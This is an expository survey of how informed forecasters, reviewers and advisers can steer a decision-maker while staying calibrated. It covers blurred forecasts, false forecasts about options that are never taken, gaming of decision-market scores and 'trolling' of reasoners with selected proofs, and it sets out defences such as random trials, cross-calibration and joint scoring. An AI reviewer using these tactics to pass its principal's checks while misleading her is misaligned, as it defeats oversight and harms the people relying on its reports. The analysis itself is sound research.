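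Even so, the reviewer can't be certain of the result. In *When Several Bayesians Agree That There Will Be No Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) give conditions under which an investigator can't design an experiment that is sure to lower the probability of a hypothesis. They also use an example to discuss how this extends to an onlooker who has a different prior but accepts the same statistical model of the data.

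That last condition matters. Suppose the reviewer has privately learned that the first module never contains a fault, while the principal still thinks all three are equally risky. The reviewer tests the first module, which always passes, and truthfully reports the result. The principal concludes that the chance of a fault is 40% and ships every update. Half of them are faulty, so she loses 0.5 per update and would have been better off with no reviewer.

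Two things could protect her. If she understands the reviewer's motives, its choice of module should make her suspicious, because this time the choice reflects something it knows. And over a long series, half of the updates to which she gave a 40% chance of a fault will be faulty, so she can see from her record that her estimates were too low. Her record shows no such error with the reviewer that shares her beliefs and tests any one module.

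### Whether an agent can bias its own inquiry

In 1967 I. J. Good proved the guarantee mentioned earlier, that a free inquiry can't lower the expected utility of the person who decides. The proof assumes that she updates by Bayes's rule and that observing doesn't affect the facts her decision depends on. The one-module test is the limiting case, since it changes what she does without raising her expected utility. So a reviewer that shares its principal's beliefs can take away the benefit of an inquiry, but it can't make her expected utility lower than it would be with no inquiry.

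Philosophers have asked the related question of whether someone who wants to believe a claim could arrange to find mostly evidence in its favour without deceiving himself. Derek Parfit thought so. In his example, a person who wants to believe in God reads books by believers and avoids books by atheists. Salow argues in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this doesn't work if the person keeps in mind how he chose the books.

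Salow argues that someone who opens a one-sided book expects to find some persuasive points in it, so his present opinion should already allow for them. If the points are weaker than he expected, the book should leave him less inclined to agree with it. Similarly, a juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because the prosecution would have found something incriminating to say about most defendants.

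Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if we can expect it to raise the claim's support on average. Neither the one-module test nor the stopping rule is biased by this definition, and Salow accepts that unbiased inquiries can still serve a motive. For example, a person who only wants his evidence to make it 90% likely that he is popular can keep asking around until it does, and then stop. Salow's conclusion therefore does not rule out selective inquiry, which can work just by moving a probability across a threshold.

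Even the narrower conclusion depends on an assumption that Salow calls the access principle, which holds that your evidence always establishes what is and isn't part of it. Salow uses an unmarked clock to show what could happen without this principle. The clock has a single hand, and the viewer can read it only to within a minute. A friend who knows whether the viewer is popular sets the hand to 53 if so, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54.

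Salow opposes a view, drawn from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's work, that the viewer's evidence is the strongest claim about the hand that he can reliably get right. On this view, if the hand is at 53, he learns only that it is between 52 and 54, which he already knew. If it is at 52, he can rule out 54, which eliminates half the ways he could be unpopular. Starting from 50%, the probability that he is popular, given his evidence, stays at 50% if he is popular and rises to 67% if he isn't. On average it rises to 58%, and it can never fall.

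The access principle fails in this story. If the viewer knew that his evidence was exactly "between 51 and 53", he could work out that the hand was at 52, which he can't tell by looking. Salow considers it absurd that anyone could gain evidence of popularity this way, and concludes that the story misdescribes the evidence. One alternative is that the evidence depends on the viewer's best guess about where the hand is, and he can know what his guess is. A best guess of 51 would then count against the hand being at 53, and so against his being popular.

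Salow then shows that, within a standard Bayesian model, biased inquiry is possible if and only if the access principle can fail. Salow admits that accepting the principle is a radical step and that some readers will prefer to conclude that biased inquiry is possible. They have a serious argument. Rational people can be wrong about almost anything, and only true claims can be evidence. So a rational person can believe something false and not realise that it isn't part of his evidence, whereas the access principle implies that his evidence would show that it isn't. If these critics are right, a reviewer might be able to raise even a rational principal's average confidence by choosing evidence whose extent she can't recognise.

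The model also leaves out logical uncertainty, which every bounded agent has. When the evidence consists of proofs that someone chose to look for, the p/q bound gives no protection.

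## Passing a calibration test while steering the listener

A principal who can't tell which tests a reviewer ran, or how likely a fault was beforehand, can still check the reviewer's track record. Jain and Perchet study an expert whom a listener trusts based on track record alone.

In each period of their model, the expert announces a probability, the listener acts, and both then see what happened. The listener knows nothing about the process behind the events or about the expert's strategy. She only compares past forecasts with past outcomes. After T periods, the expert passes her test if

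$$\sum_{f}\frac{N_T[f]}{T}\,\big\|\bar\omega_T[f]-f\big\|\;\le\;\varepsilon_T$$

Here N<sub>T</sub>[f] is the number of periods in which the expert announced the forecast f, and ω̄<sub>T</sub>[f] gives the actual frequencies of the outcomes in those periods. The sum is the average distance between forecast and frequency, and ε<sub>T</sub> is the margin of error. While the expert passes, the listener responds to each forecast with the action that would be best if it were right. Whenever the expert fails, he incurs a penalty and the listener ignores him until he passes again.

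Their example is a rain forecaster. Each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so a truthful expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The table shows three sets of forecasts for the same ten days, with a margin of 0.1.

| Forecasts | Rain on days with the higher forecast | Rain on days with the lower forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
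| 80% and 20% (truthful) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Pass |
| 60% and 40% (blurred) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Pass |
| 100% and 0% (extreme) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Fail |

The blurred forecasts are as well calibrated as the truthful ones. The expert can announce 60% on two thirds of the days when he believes the chance of rain is 80% and on one third of the days when he believes it is 20%, and announce 40% on the rest. It then rains on 60% of the "60%" days, because ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%.

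### What an informed expert can gain by blurring

Jain and Perchet's main results concern stationary ergodic processes, which are roughly those whose odds don't drift over time and whose long-run frequencies are the same on every run. For these processes, they prove that the long-run distribution of calibrated forecasts is always a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of truthful forecasts. This means the expert can pool some of his truthful forecasts and announce the average of each pool. He can produce any contraction that uses finitely many forecasts, but forecasts more extreme than his knowledge supports will fail the test.

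It follows that the expert's highest long-run average payoff equals the persuasion value, which is what he could get in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory by committing in advance to a rule for what to announce:

$$\mathrm{Per}(C)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal M(C)}\ \mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[\hat u(f)\big]$$

C is the distribution of truthful forecasts, M(C) is the set of its contractions, and û(f) is the expert's expected payoff when the listener acts on the forecast f.

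Suppose the rain forecaster sells umbrellas, and the listener buys one whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 60%. Truthful forecasts sell umbrellas on half the days. If he instead announces 60% on every day when he believes the chance is 80%, and on half the days when he believes it is 20%, he sells umbrellas on 75% of days and still passes the test. He can't announce 60% every day, because it would rain on only half of those days and he would fail. The test therefore holds him to proportions that he would otherwise have to promise to follow.

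The theorem needs some further assumptions. The truthful forecasts must take only finitely many values. The margin of error must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that an honest expert almost always passes. (After a single day, even a truthful forecast of 80% is far from the observed frequency, which is either 0% or 100%.)

The penalty for failing the test must also be large. Otherwise, the expert might sometimes fail on purpose to get a more favourable mix of weather on the days when the listener trusts him. Jain and Perchet show that his gain from this is at most proportional to the share of days on which he fails, so a penalty above (1 + √2)L for each of those days outweighs it, where L measures the largest payoff at stake for him. For an umbrella seller who earns 1 per sale in any weather, this threshold is about 3.4.

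### Tests that tolerate some error

A calibration test on a finite record has to allow some error, and a forecaster can exploit that allowance. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) measure the error as the average gap between each forecast and the true frequency behind it, and cap it at ε. For a forecaster whose payoff depends only on what the listener does, they prove that an optimal strategy may make the highest forecasts too high and the lowest too low, but keeps those in between exact.

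Consider a software reviewer that knows which updates are faulty, when half of them are and the principal ships at 60% confidence that the code is sound. Let R be the share of updates that the reviewer labels "60% sound", and s the share of those that really are. Sound updates make up half the total, so Rs is at most 0.5. The cap on error means that R(0.6 − s) is at most ε. Adding the two gives

$$0.6R\;\le\;0.5+\varepsilon$$

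If the calibration test has no tolerance, the reviewer can get at most 83.3% of updates shipped. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points it can get 91.7% shipped, and with 10 points it can get all of them shipped. The principal's expected payoff per update falls from 0 to −0.25 and then to −0.5. Only an exact test guarantees that following the reviewer is no worse than rejecting everything.

The principal can defend herself by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on past occasions when the forecaster gave that number, a simple procedure described in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023). With a tolerance of 5 points, only 54.5% of the updates labelled "60% sound" are sound, so she would stop shipping them if she made this correction.

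Tolerance can also help the listener. Feng and Tang construct an example in which her expected payoff rises from 0 under an exact test to about 2.2 at a tolerance of 0.05. The forecaster then has an incentive to stop pooling two kinds of case, and so sometimes announces a certainty that the listener can profit from. If the tolerance is any higher, that certainty becomes unreliable and acting on it exposes her to an unlimited loss.

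### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster who never randomises can lose. For example, if it rains exactly on the days when he puts the chance of rain below 50%, his forecasts will be badly calibrated. But one who randomises can bring his forecasts as close as he likes to the actual frequencies, whatever sequence Nature picks.

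*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing Nature's strategy. If he knew the strategy, including any chance element, he could announce the correct probability each day and be calibrated. The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every strategy Nature might use. Hart also shows that N³ periods are enough to reduce the error to 1/N, so an error of 0.1 takes at most a thousand days.

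Jain and Perchet ask how much such a forecaster can gain from the listener when outcomes follow a Markov chain, meaning that the odds for the next outcome depend only on the last few outcomes. A forecaster who doesn't know the chain can guarantee himself roughly what he would get by always announcing the long-run average. For the umbrella seller, that guaranteed amount is zero, because he sells no umbrellas when he announces the average of 50%. If he knows the weather pattern, he can sell umbrellas on 75% of days.

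The software reviewer facing a 30% fault rate has nothing to gain from such knowledge, since announcing the average already gets every update shipped.

### Blurred reports and missing inquiry

A reviewer that hasn't investigated doesn't need Foster and Vohra's method to pass a calibration test, because it can report what it believes. A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian is certain, under his own prior, that his forecasts will be calibrated. If the reviewer has the right base rate, its forecasts will in fact be calibrated.

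A reviewer who blurs what she knows can have the same record as one who investigates less. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 updates from the earlier three-module example, in which half are faulty. Ann tests all three modules, so she knows which updates are faulty. She announces a 40% chance of a fault for all 500 sound updates and 333 of the faulty ones, and 100% for the rest. Ben tests one module and honestly announces 40% when it passes and 100% when it fails. Both end up with about 833 updates marked 40% and 167 marked 100%, with the same number of faults in each group, so no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish them.

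Requiring honest reports would help the principal with Ann but not with Ben. When Ann announces 40%, she already knows from her tests whether the update is faulty, so she is misstating her belief. If the principal could make Ann report what she believes, the principal would ship only sound code and expect 1 per update instead of 0. Ben already reports what he believes, so if the principal asks him for a finer forecast, he can only repeat "40%". She would have to ask him for another test, and to do that she would need to know that another test is worth running.

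Part of Jain and Perchet's analysis also applies to Ben. Each of his honest forecasts is an average over what a full investigation would have shown. His forecasts are therefore a contraction of the fully informed ones, and the persuasion value for a fully informed expert is an upper limit on what he can gain. But he may be unable to reach that limit, because he needs a test that divides the updates in the right way, while Ann can create any contraction by choosing what to announce. If the only test available always revealed the fault, Ben could get no more than half of the updates shipped.

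An honest agent passes the calibration test in the long run, so the penalty for failing doesn't constrain it. Feng and Tang's results on tolerance don't apply to it either, because exploiting the tolerance requires announcing probabilities the agent doesn't believe.

A stricter score would penalise both reviewers. Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts sort the cases. In one of their examples, it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a refinement score of 0 and the second 0.25, where lower is better. Ann and Ben each score 0.2, compared with 0 for an honest reviewer who tests everything.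 The principal can tell from the score that her reviewer's forecasts fall short of certainty, but not whether the missing information was withheld, never sought or impossible to get.

A second expert can help with this. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each expert's forecasts separately for every combination of forecasts from the others. An informed expert is sure to pass. When an informed expert is present, an ignorant one has any chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes. If a second reviewer tested all three modules and reported honestly, it would split the updates that Ann and Ben marked 40% into sound and faulty ones. But this works only if the second reviewer makes the inquiry that the first one skipped. Two reviewers that stopped after the same module would agree and both pass.

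### What "no regret" leaves out

Jain and Perchet defend relying on calibrated forecasts by proving that a listener who follows them has no regret in the long run. This means that, for each forecast, no fixed action would have done better on average over the periods when the expert announced it. For example, a principal who ships every update marked 40% would not have gained by rejecting them all.

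In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) score each forecast by the listener's loss from acting on it, and show that her regret then equals the calibration score. When they measure regret against comparisons that can use finer information than the forecasts themselves, it rises or stays the same as the information gets finer.

In the original software review, with its 30% fault rate, the principal ships everything and has no regret, because rejecting everything would earn her less. But if she were compared with a policy that could use the result of the test the reviewer skipped, her regret would be 0.9 per update, which equals the value of the test.

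She could calculate this larger regret by obtaining the reviewer's test results, but only if the reviewer ran the test and blurred its report, rather than never running it. Without those results, she may later learn which updates were faulty, and therefore how much she would have earned with perfect foresight, but not how much of that a feasible test could have gained her.

A listener who learns from experience instead of applying a calibration test can end up worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a listener who responds to each message with the action that has worked best after it in the past. The expert can always get at least the persuasion value from her, and sometimes more. In their example, he uses two messages consistently for the first half of the game and then swaps their meanings. Her accumulated experience changes slowly, so she keeps choosing the wrong action, and his average payoff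 rises from 2 to about 2.55. He has to know which case is which to do this, so an agent that has learned nothing about the individual cases can't do the same.

All these results assume that the listener sees the outcome after every forecast, but a principal who rejects an update may never find out whether it was faulty.

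## Forecasts about actions that are never taken

Forecasts that guide a choice usually take the form "if you do A, the chance of success is x". A principal can check such a forecast only if she does A, so an adviser whose forecasts guide her choice also influences which of them she can check.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a set of conditional forecasts observationally correct if they are right about every option the decision-maker might take after hearing them, and counterfactually correct if they are right about the options she will not take. A track record contains evidence only about observational correctness.

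### A perfect record with a false forecast

Suppose a principal repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. A succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%, but she doesn't know this, so she takes whichever option her adviser rates higher. The adviser wants her to take B, so it reports a 20% chance of success for A and 50% for B. She takes B every time and succeeds in 50% of cases, when A would have given her 80%. She can check only the forecasts for B, and those are calibrated.

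The umbrella seller could make sales on at most 75% of days while staying calibrated, because all his forecasts entered the record. This adviser's forecast for A never enters the record, so the adviser could stay calibrated and get B chosen every time, even if A would always succeed.

This adviser lies about A, but an adviser that never studied A can get the same result honestly. Suppose A is a new technique, and one in five new techniques succeeds 80% of the time while the rest succeed 5% of the time. The average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, so an adviser that knows nothing more about A should forecast 20%. A study would reveal which kind of technique A is. An adviser that wants B has no reason to run the study, because the only finding that could change the principal's choice would lead her to A. Without the study, it makes the same forecasts as the adviser that lies and has the same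 record.

Monitoring of medical prediction models has a similar gap. If a model wrongly predicts that certain patients will do badly even with treatment, doctors may stop treating them, and the patients then do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that such a harmful model can still distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk patients after hospitals adopt it. Calibration is no better a safeguard, because the paper proves that a model calibrated both before and after adoption does not improve treatment decisions. If the same forecasts fit the outcomes at both times, either doctors have not changed how they treat patients or the changes had no effect.

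### Scores that reward steering

The adviser in the example had its own reason to prefer B, but an expert who cares only about his score may also steer the decision. This problem arose in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a decision market, experts forecast what would happen under each of several options, and the decision-maker uses the final forecasts to choose one. Hanson suggested scoring only the forecasts for the option she takes. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that this can reward false forecasts.

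Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. The market pays him for how much he improves the forecast.

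If he corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company picks wind, ignores the solar forecasts and pays him nothing. If he also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, and he expects a payment of 2/9. He doesn't care which source the company uses, but by his own estimates his lie lowers its chance of profit from 40% to 33%.

A score can also reward an expert for steering towards options that are easy to predict. Under the Brier score, if an event has probability p and an expert forecasts f, his expected penalty is

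$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-Y)^2\big]=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The term (f − p)² measures his error, while p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is even to someone who knows p. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. An honest expert gets the better option chosen and has an expected penalty of 0.25. If he falsely reports 20% for the better option, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and his expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

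Boeken and colleagues show that the decision-maker can remove the expert's incentive to steer her towards easy questions by estimating p(1 − p) from repeated outcomes and subtracting it from the penalty. But the expert still faces no penalty for a false forecast about an option she never takes.

### Giving every option a chance

No scoring rule can fix that if some option has no chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues prove this by considering two experts who disagree only about what would happen if the decision-maker took option A. If the decision-maker never takes A, any given report earns both experts the same expected score, so the same report is best for both, even though they would have to give different reports to be honest.

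The repair, which Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, is to give every option a positive probability, choose at random according to those probabilities, and divide the score by the probability of the option chosen:

$$S(a,y)=\frac{1}{R(a)}\,\bar S(f_a,y)$$

Here R(a) is the probability of taking option a, f<sub>a</sub> is the forecast for it, y is the outcome and S̄ is an ordinary scoring rule such as the Brier score. When the decision-maker takes an unlikely option, its score counts for proportionately more, so the expected total is the same as if she had tried every option and scored every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides each mark by that chance, the expected grade is the same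 as if the assistant had marked everything.

Suppose the principal takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If the adviser reports 20% for A instead of 80%, she takes A only 5% of the time, so the score for A's forecast is multiplied by 20 when she does. Before this weighting, the false report adds (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 to the adviser's expected penalty each time she takes A. Averaged over all decisions, it adds 5% × 20 × 0.36 = 0.36, the same as if she checked the forecast for A every time.

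| Forecasts for A and B | Usual choice | Adviser's expected penalty | Principal's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% (honest) | A | 0.41 | 78.5% |
| 20% and 50% | B | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| Just under 65% and just over 65% | B | 0.455 | 51.5% |

The last row shows the lie that gets B chosen with the smallest added penalty, only 0.045. Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which option the decision-maker takes. If the adviser instead gains v each time the decision-maker takes B, this lie gains it an extra 0.9v on average, because it raises the chance of B from 5% to 95%. The adviser then does better by lying whenever v is more than 0.05.

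The principal can multiply all the penalties by a constant, but lying is still worthwhile when the two options' success rates are close enough, because the smallest penalty for a lie is only that constant times half the square of the gap between them. For example, if v is 1 and she multiplies the penalties by 100, lying is worthwhile when the gap is less than about 13 percentage points. A lie harms her less in those cases because the options are almost equally good.

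The principal could instead offset the adviser's interest in B with a payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall, and a mayor who will hold a ceremony either there or in the park, depending on the forecast. On top of a normal score for accuracy, the mayor can pay the forecaster an amount that offsets what he gains or loses from her decision. In Boutilier's model the decision doesn't affect the weather, so the mayor can check every forecast. In the example with A and B, the principal would need both the inverse-probability weights and a payment of v whenever she takes A, and she has to know v to set that payment. Boutilier also derives limits on how far the expert will misreport, and how much the principal can lose, when she knows v only roughly.

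### The cost of taking worse options

With an honest adviser, random trials reduce the principal's success rate only from 80% to 78.5%. This reduction grows with the number of options. If there are ten options and she gives each of the nine worse ones a 5% chance, she takes a worse option 45% of the time.

The expected loss from this kind of check also depends on how bad the worst option is. To check a software reviewer's warnings this way, the principal would have to release some of the updates it flags as faulty. If she releases 5% of them and a faulty release causes a loss of 3, her average loss per correct warning is 0.15. If a faulty release caused a loss of a million, the average would be 50,000.

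Chen and colleagues note that the decision maker can make the chance of a worse option as small as she likes. But at a chance of 0.1% the weight is 1,000, so the adviser's pay depends heavily on very rare trials. Their result assumes that the adviser cares only about its average pay. The adviser must also believe that she will carry out the trials, even though she would rather not take an option once she has heard it is bad. She also has to know the probabilities she used, which she may not if she chooses by judgement rather than with a random number.

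Several proposals let a decision maker take the best option every time. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast a proxy and bases the choice on those forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert to recommend an option in return for a share of the profit, which gives him a reason to recommend the one he thinks best unless he has a larger stake in another.

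In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Hudson proposes a competition between two predictors, with AI systems in mind. Each receives its own score minus the other's. If both are honest and equally well informed, each expects zero whichever option the principal takes, so neither gains by steering her. Suppose she judges each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If one predictor reports 20% for A and the other reports 80%, she takes A, and the first expects to lose 0.36 to the second. If one predictor exaggerates the chances of B enough that she takes it, that predictor loses points. But if neither has studied A, both honestly report 20% and she takes B.

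Random trials can make up for a lack of study if the same technique comes up repeatedly. In 200 decisions, the principal would try A about ten times. If A is one of the good techniques, it would succeed about eight times instead of the two that the adviser's forecast implied, and she could correct the forecast herself.

If each decision involves a different new technique, her trials reveal no error, because one technique in five is good and the trials succeed 20% of the time, as forecast. The weighted score gives the adviser some reason to study, because knowing which techniques are good would reduce its expected penalty for A from 0.16 to 0.07. It would weigh this benefit against the resources the study would take and, if it wants B, against the one-in-five chance that the study would lead her to choose A. Chen and colleagues assume that experts already have their beliefs and leave out the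 resources needed to acquire information.

### Untaken actions inside one agent

An agent that acts on its own forecasts can make the same mistake without any adviser. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) considers an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent uses the prices of a logical inductor to estimate what it would get from each option, then takes the one with the higher estimate. Garrabrant shows that for some logical inductors, this agent settles on the $5.

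Suppose one trader in the market starts with most of the wealth. Traders can make conditional bets, which are void if the condition turns out false. This trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and almost nothing if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The bet about the $5 was accurate and the bet about the $10 is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders don't have enough money to move the prices much, and they can't profit from knowing better because their bets about the $10 are void too. The market still meets the logical induction criterion, which puts no effective limit on beliefs about an action the agent never takes.

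The usual fix is to make the agent explore by taking any action it thinks it has less than a small probability ε of taking. The bets about the $10 then sometimes count, the misleading trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 except on a fraction ε of occasions. In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether it would be enough for the market to give each action some chance of happening. Another replied that the action has to happen sometimes, because otherwise the bets are still void.

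Garrabrant has two objections to this fix. First, an agent that makes many decisions may eventually explore something disastrous. Second, an action can have different consequences when the agent takes it to explore than when it takes it as its usual policy. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the predicted probability that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105 each time. But by the time the agent explores, the prediction has already been made, so taking the $10 always pays $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and gets little more than $10 each time.

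The principal's random trials can mislead her in the same way. For example, if A is a security measure, an occasional trial shows how well it works against attackers who expect B.

Oesterheld and colleagues agree that randomising would solve the $5 and $10 problem, but they don't want to make it a requirement of rationality. Their criterion solves the problem without randomising. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a $10 reward passes every test, so eventually the agent must take the $10.

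An agent may not need to explore if it can prove what an action would yield. Another reader of Garrabrant's post pointed out that a logical inductor modified to give probability 1 to everything already proved would get the $5 and $10 problem right. This helps only when the agent has enough computing power to find the proof and chooses to look for it.

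## Choosing which proofs to look at

Whoever chooses which proofs to look for can also influence what a reasoner believes, even if every proof is valid. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski (2016) considers a reasoner that starts with a probability for every mathematical sentence and updates by Bayes's rule whenever it sees a proof. He shows that someone who picks the proofs, whom he calls a troll, can push the reasoner's confidence in a wide range of open claims as close to 0 or 1 as they like, and then back again, while showing it only true theorems.

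A theorem here is a sentence that can be proved in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what computer programs do. A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem.

### Halving the odds

The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes four assumptions about the reasoner. A program can compute the reasoner's probabilities, and those probabilities respect the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner gives no theorem a probability of zero. When it sees a proof of a sentence, it conditions on that sentence being true.

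Let x be a claim the reasoner is unsure about. The troll finds a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely if x is true, and shows it a proof of "x implies t". Such a proof must exist, because any claim implies a theorem. The proof rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the probability of x. It rules out none of the cases where x is false. So

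$$\frac{P(x\mid x\to t)}{P(\neg x\mid x\to t)}=\frac{P(x\wedge t)}{P(\neg x)}\;\le\;\frac12\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\neg x)}$$

and the odds of x at least halve. For example, if x starts at 50% and t is 50% likely given x, the proof removes 25 of the 50 percentage points that belonged to x. The remaining 25 are a third of the 75 that are left, so the probability of x falls to 33.3%.

The troll can always find a suitable t. If it couldn't, the reasoner would give every theorem a probability above 50% given x, and therefore every refutable sentence a probability below 50%. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these probabilities. Logicians have proved that no program that always gives an answer can separate them all. The same argument applies after each update, so the troll can repeat this indefinitely. To raise the probability of x, it does the same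 with the negation of x.

The table shows what happens if x starts at 50% and each new theorem is exactly 50% likely given x and the implications already proved.

| Implications proved | Probability of x | Chance the reasoner gave at the start that all of them were true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 33.3% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 51.6% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
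| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Mathematicians can react to proofs in a similar way. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, the result that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, so learning about it may make someone less confident in that axiom. This is a reasonable response to one surprising consequence, but the troll exploits it by showing only surprising consequences of x and no consequences of its negation.

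### Why the p/q bound doesn't help

In the software review, the p/q bound limited how often a reviewer could raise the principal's confidence from p to q. Now suppose the principal reasons in the way just described, and x is the sentence "this update is sound". She starts with 50% confidence in each update and ships it if her confidence reaches 60%. A single well-chosen proof raises her confidence to at least 66.7%, so the reviewer can get every update shipped instead of at most 83.3% of them. If half the updates are faulty, she loses an average of 0.5 per update.

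The bound still holds for what she herself expects. Before she sees the first proof in the table, she gives "x implies t" a 75% chance of being true, in which case her confidence in x would fall to 33.3%, and a 25% chance of being false, in which case x would have to be true. Her average confidence in x afterwards is 0.75 × 33.3% + 0.25 × 100% = 50%, the same as before.

But the implication is a theorem, so it could never have turned out false, and the troll knew this when choosing it. The last column of the table is also the p/q bound for the principal's confidence in the negation of x. At the start, she gives only a 50.05% chance that all ten implications are true, whereas the troll can be certain of proving them all.

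The reviewer that secretly knew the first module never had faults had a similar advantage. The principal could have removed that advantage by learning the same fact. She can't remove the troll's advantage this way, because a reasoner of this kind always considers some theorems unlikely.

### Misleading oneself

In Demski's own version of the result, the reasoner conditions on the fact that a sentence has a proof, rather than on the sentence itself. He had hoped this would make its responses to proofs better behaved, but the troll still succeeds under slightly different conditions. It can lower the reasoner's probability for x if the reasoner is unsure whether x is refutable, and raise it if the reasoner is unsure whether x is provable.

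The troll can also keep some probabilities swinging forever, ever closer to both 0 and 1, by inserting its own proofs into any ordinary sequence of proofs. This happens with sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The troll can also manipulate many sentences that someone will eventually prove or refute, which is Demski's answer to the objection that beliefs about undecidable sentences don't matter much. In the software review, the principal may have to decide before anyone finds the proof or refutation.

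His main worry is that such reasoners could mislead themselves. An agent that runs its own search for proofs has to look at some before others, and an unfortunate order would affect it as a troll would. For instance, it might keep finding surprising consequences of x and leave the consequences of not-x for later. It would then sincerely report a low probability for x.

By conservation of expected evidence, the agent couldn't expect this to happen, but its search habits could still shift its beliefs in one direction every time. Demski asks whether any principles for choosing the next proof would prevent this.

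### Modelling the selector

Bayesians usually answer that a reasoner should take into account how someone chose the evidence. *Filtered evidence*, a short reference entry, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and adds that such evidence can still be useful.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. A speaker flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability rises from 50% to 88.9%. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls from 50% to 5.9%. The listener should therefore condition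 on the fact that the speaker reported these flips, as well as on their results.

Demski reports that a colleague suggested the same remedy for the troll. A reasoner that expected to see evidence against x whether or not x was true would have no reason to change its mind on seeing it. Demski replied that he hadn't found a good way to model this.

He soon sketched an argument that predicting the troll wouldn't be enough. Suppose the troll goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in some simple order and proves that x implies each one. After n proofs, the odds of x are the original odds multiplied by the probability, given x, that the reasoner initially assigned to the first n theorems all being true. To keep the probability of x from falling to zero, the reasoner must have given a positive probability to every theorem of arithmetic being true at once. No computable and coherent reasoner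 can do that. Even a reasoner with much more computing power than the troll can't become confident in the theorems quickly enough.

The AI can protect itself by proving the implications before the troll does, because the troll's proofs then give it nothing to update on. This works only if the AI doesn't reorder its search in response to the troll. It also doesn't protect the AI if its own search order is bad.

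In 2020 Demski proved a further result about a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker. The following four premises can't all be true:

- A program can compute the listener's probabilities.
- For every sentence X, the probabilities of X and its negation add up to at most 1.
- The listener believes the speaker is honest. More exactly, the listener distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X at time t", and gives X a probability of 1 conditional on any such claim that has a positive probability.
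- The listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker will eventually state all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else, and enough confirming statements can raise this above 50%.

Once the listener is more than 50% confident in that hypothesis, it must give a probability above 50% to the speaker eventually claiming any given theorem. Since it trusts the speaker, it must also give each theorem a probability above 50%, and therefore each refutable sentence a probability below 50%. Its probabilities would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

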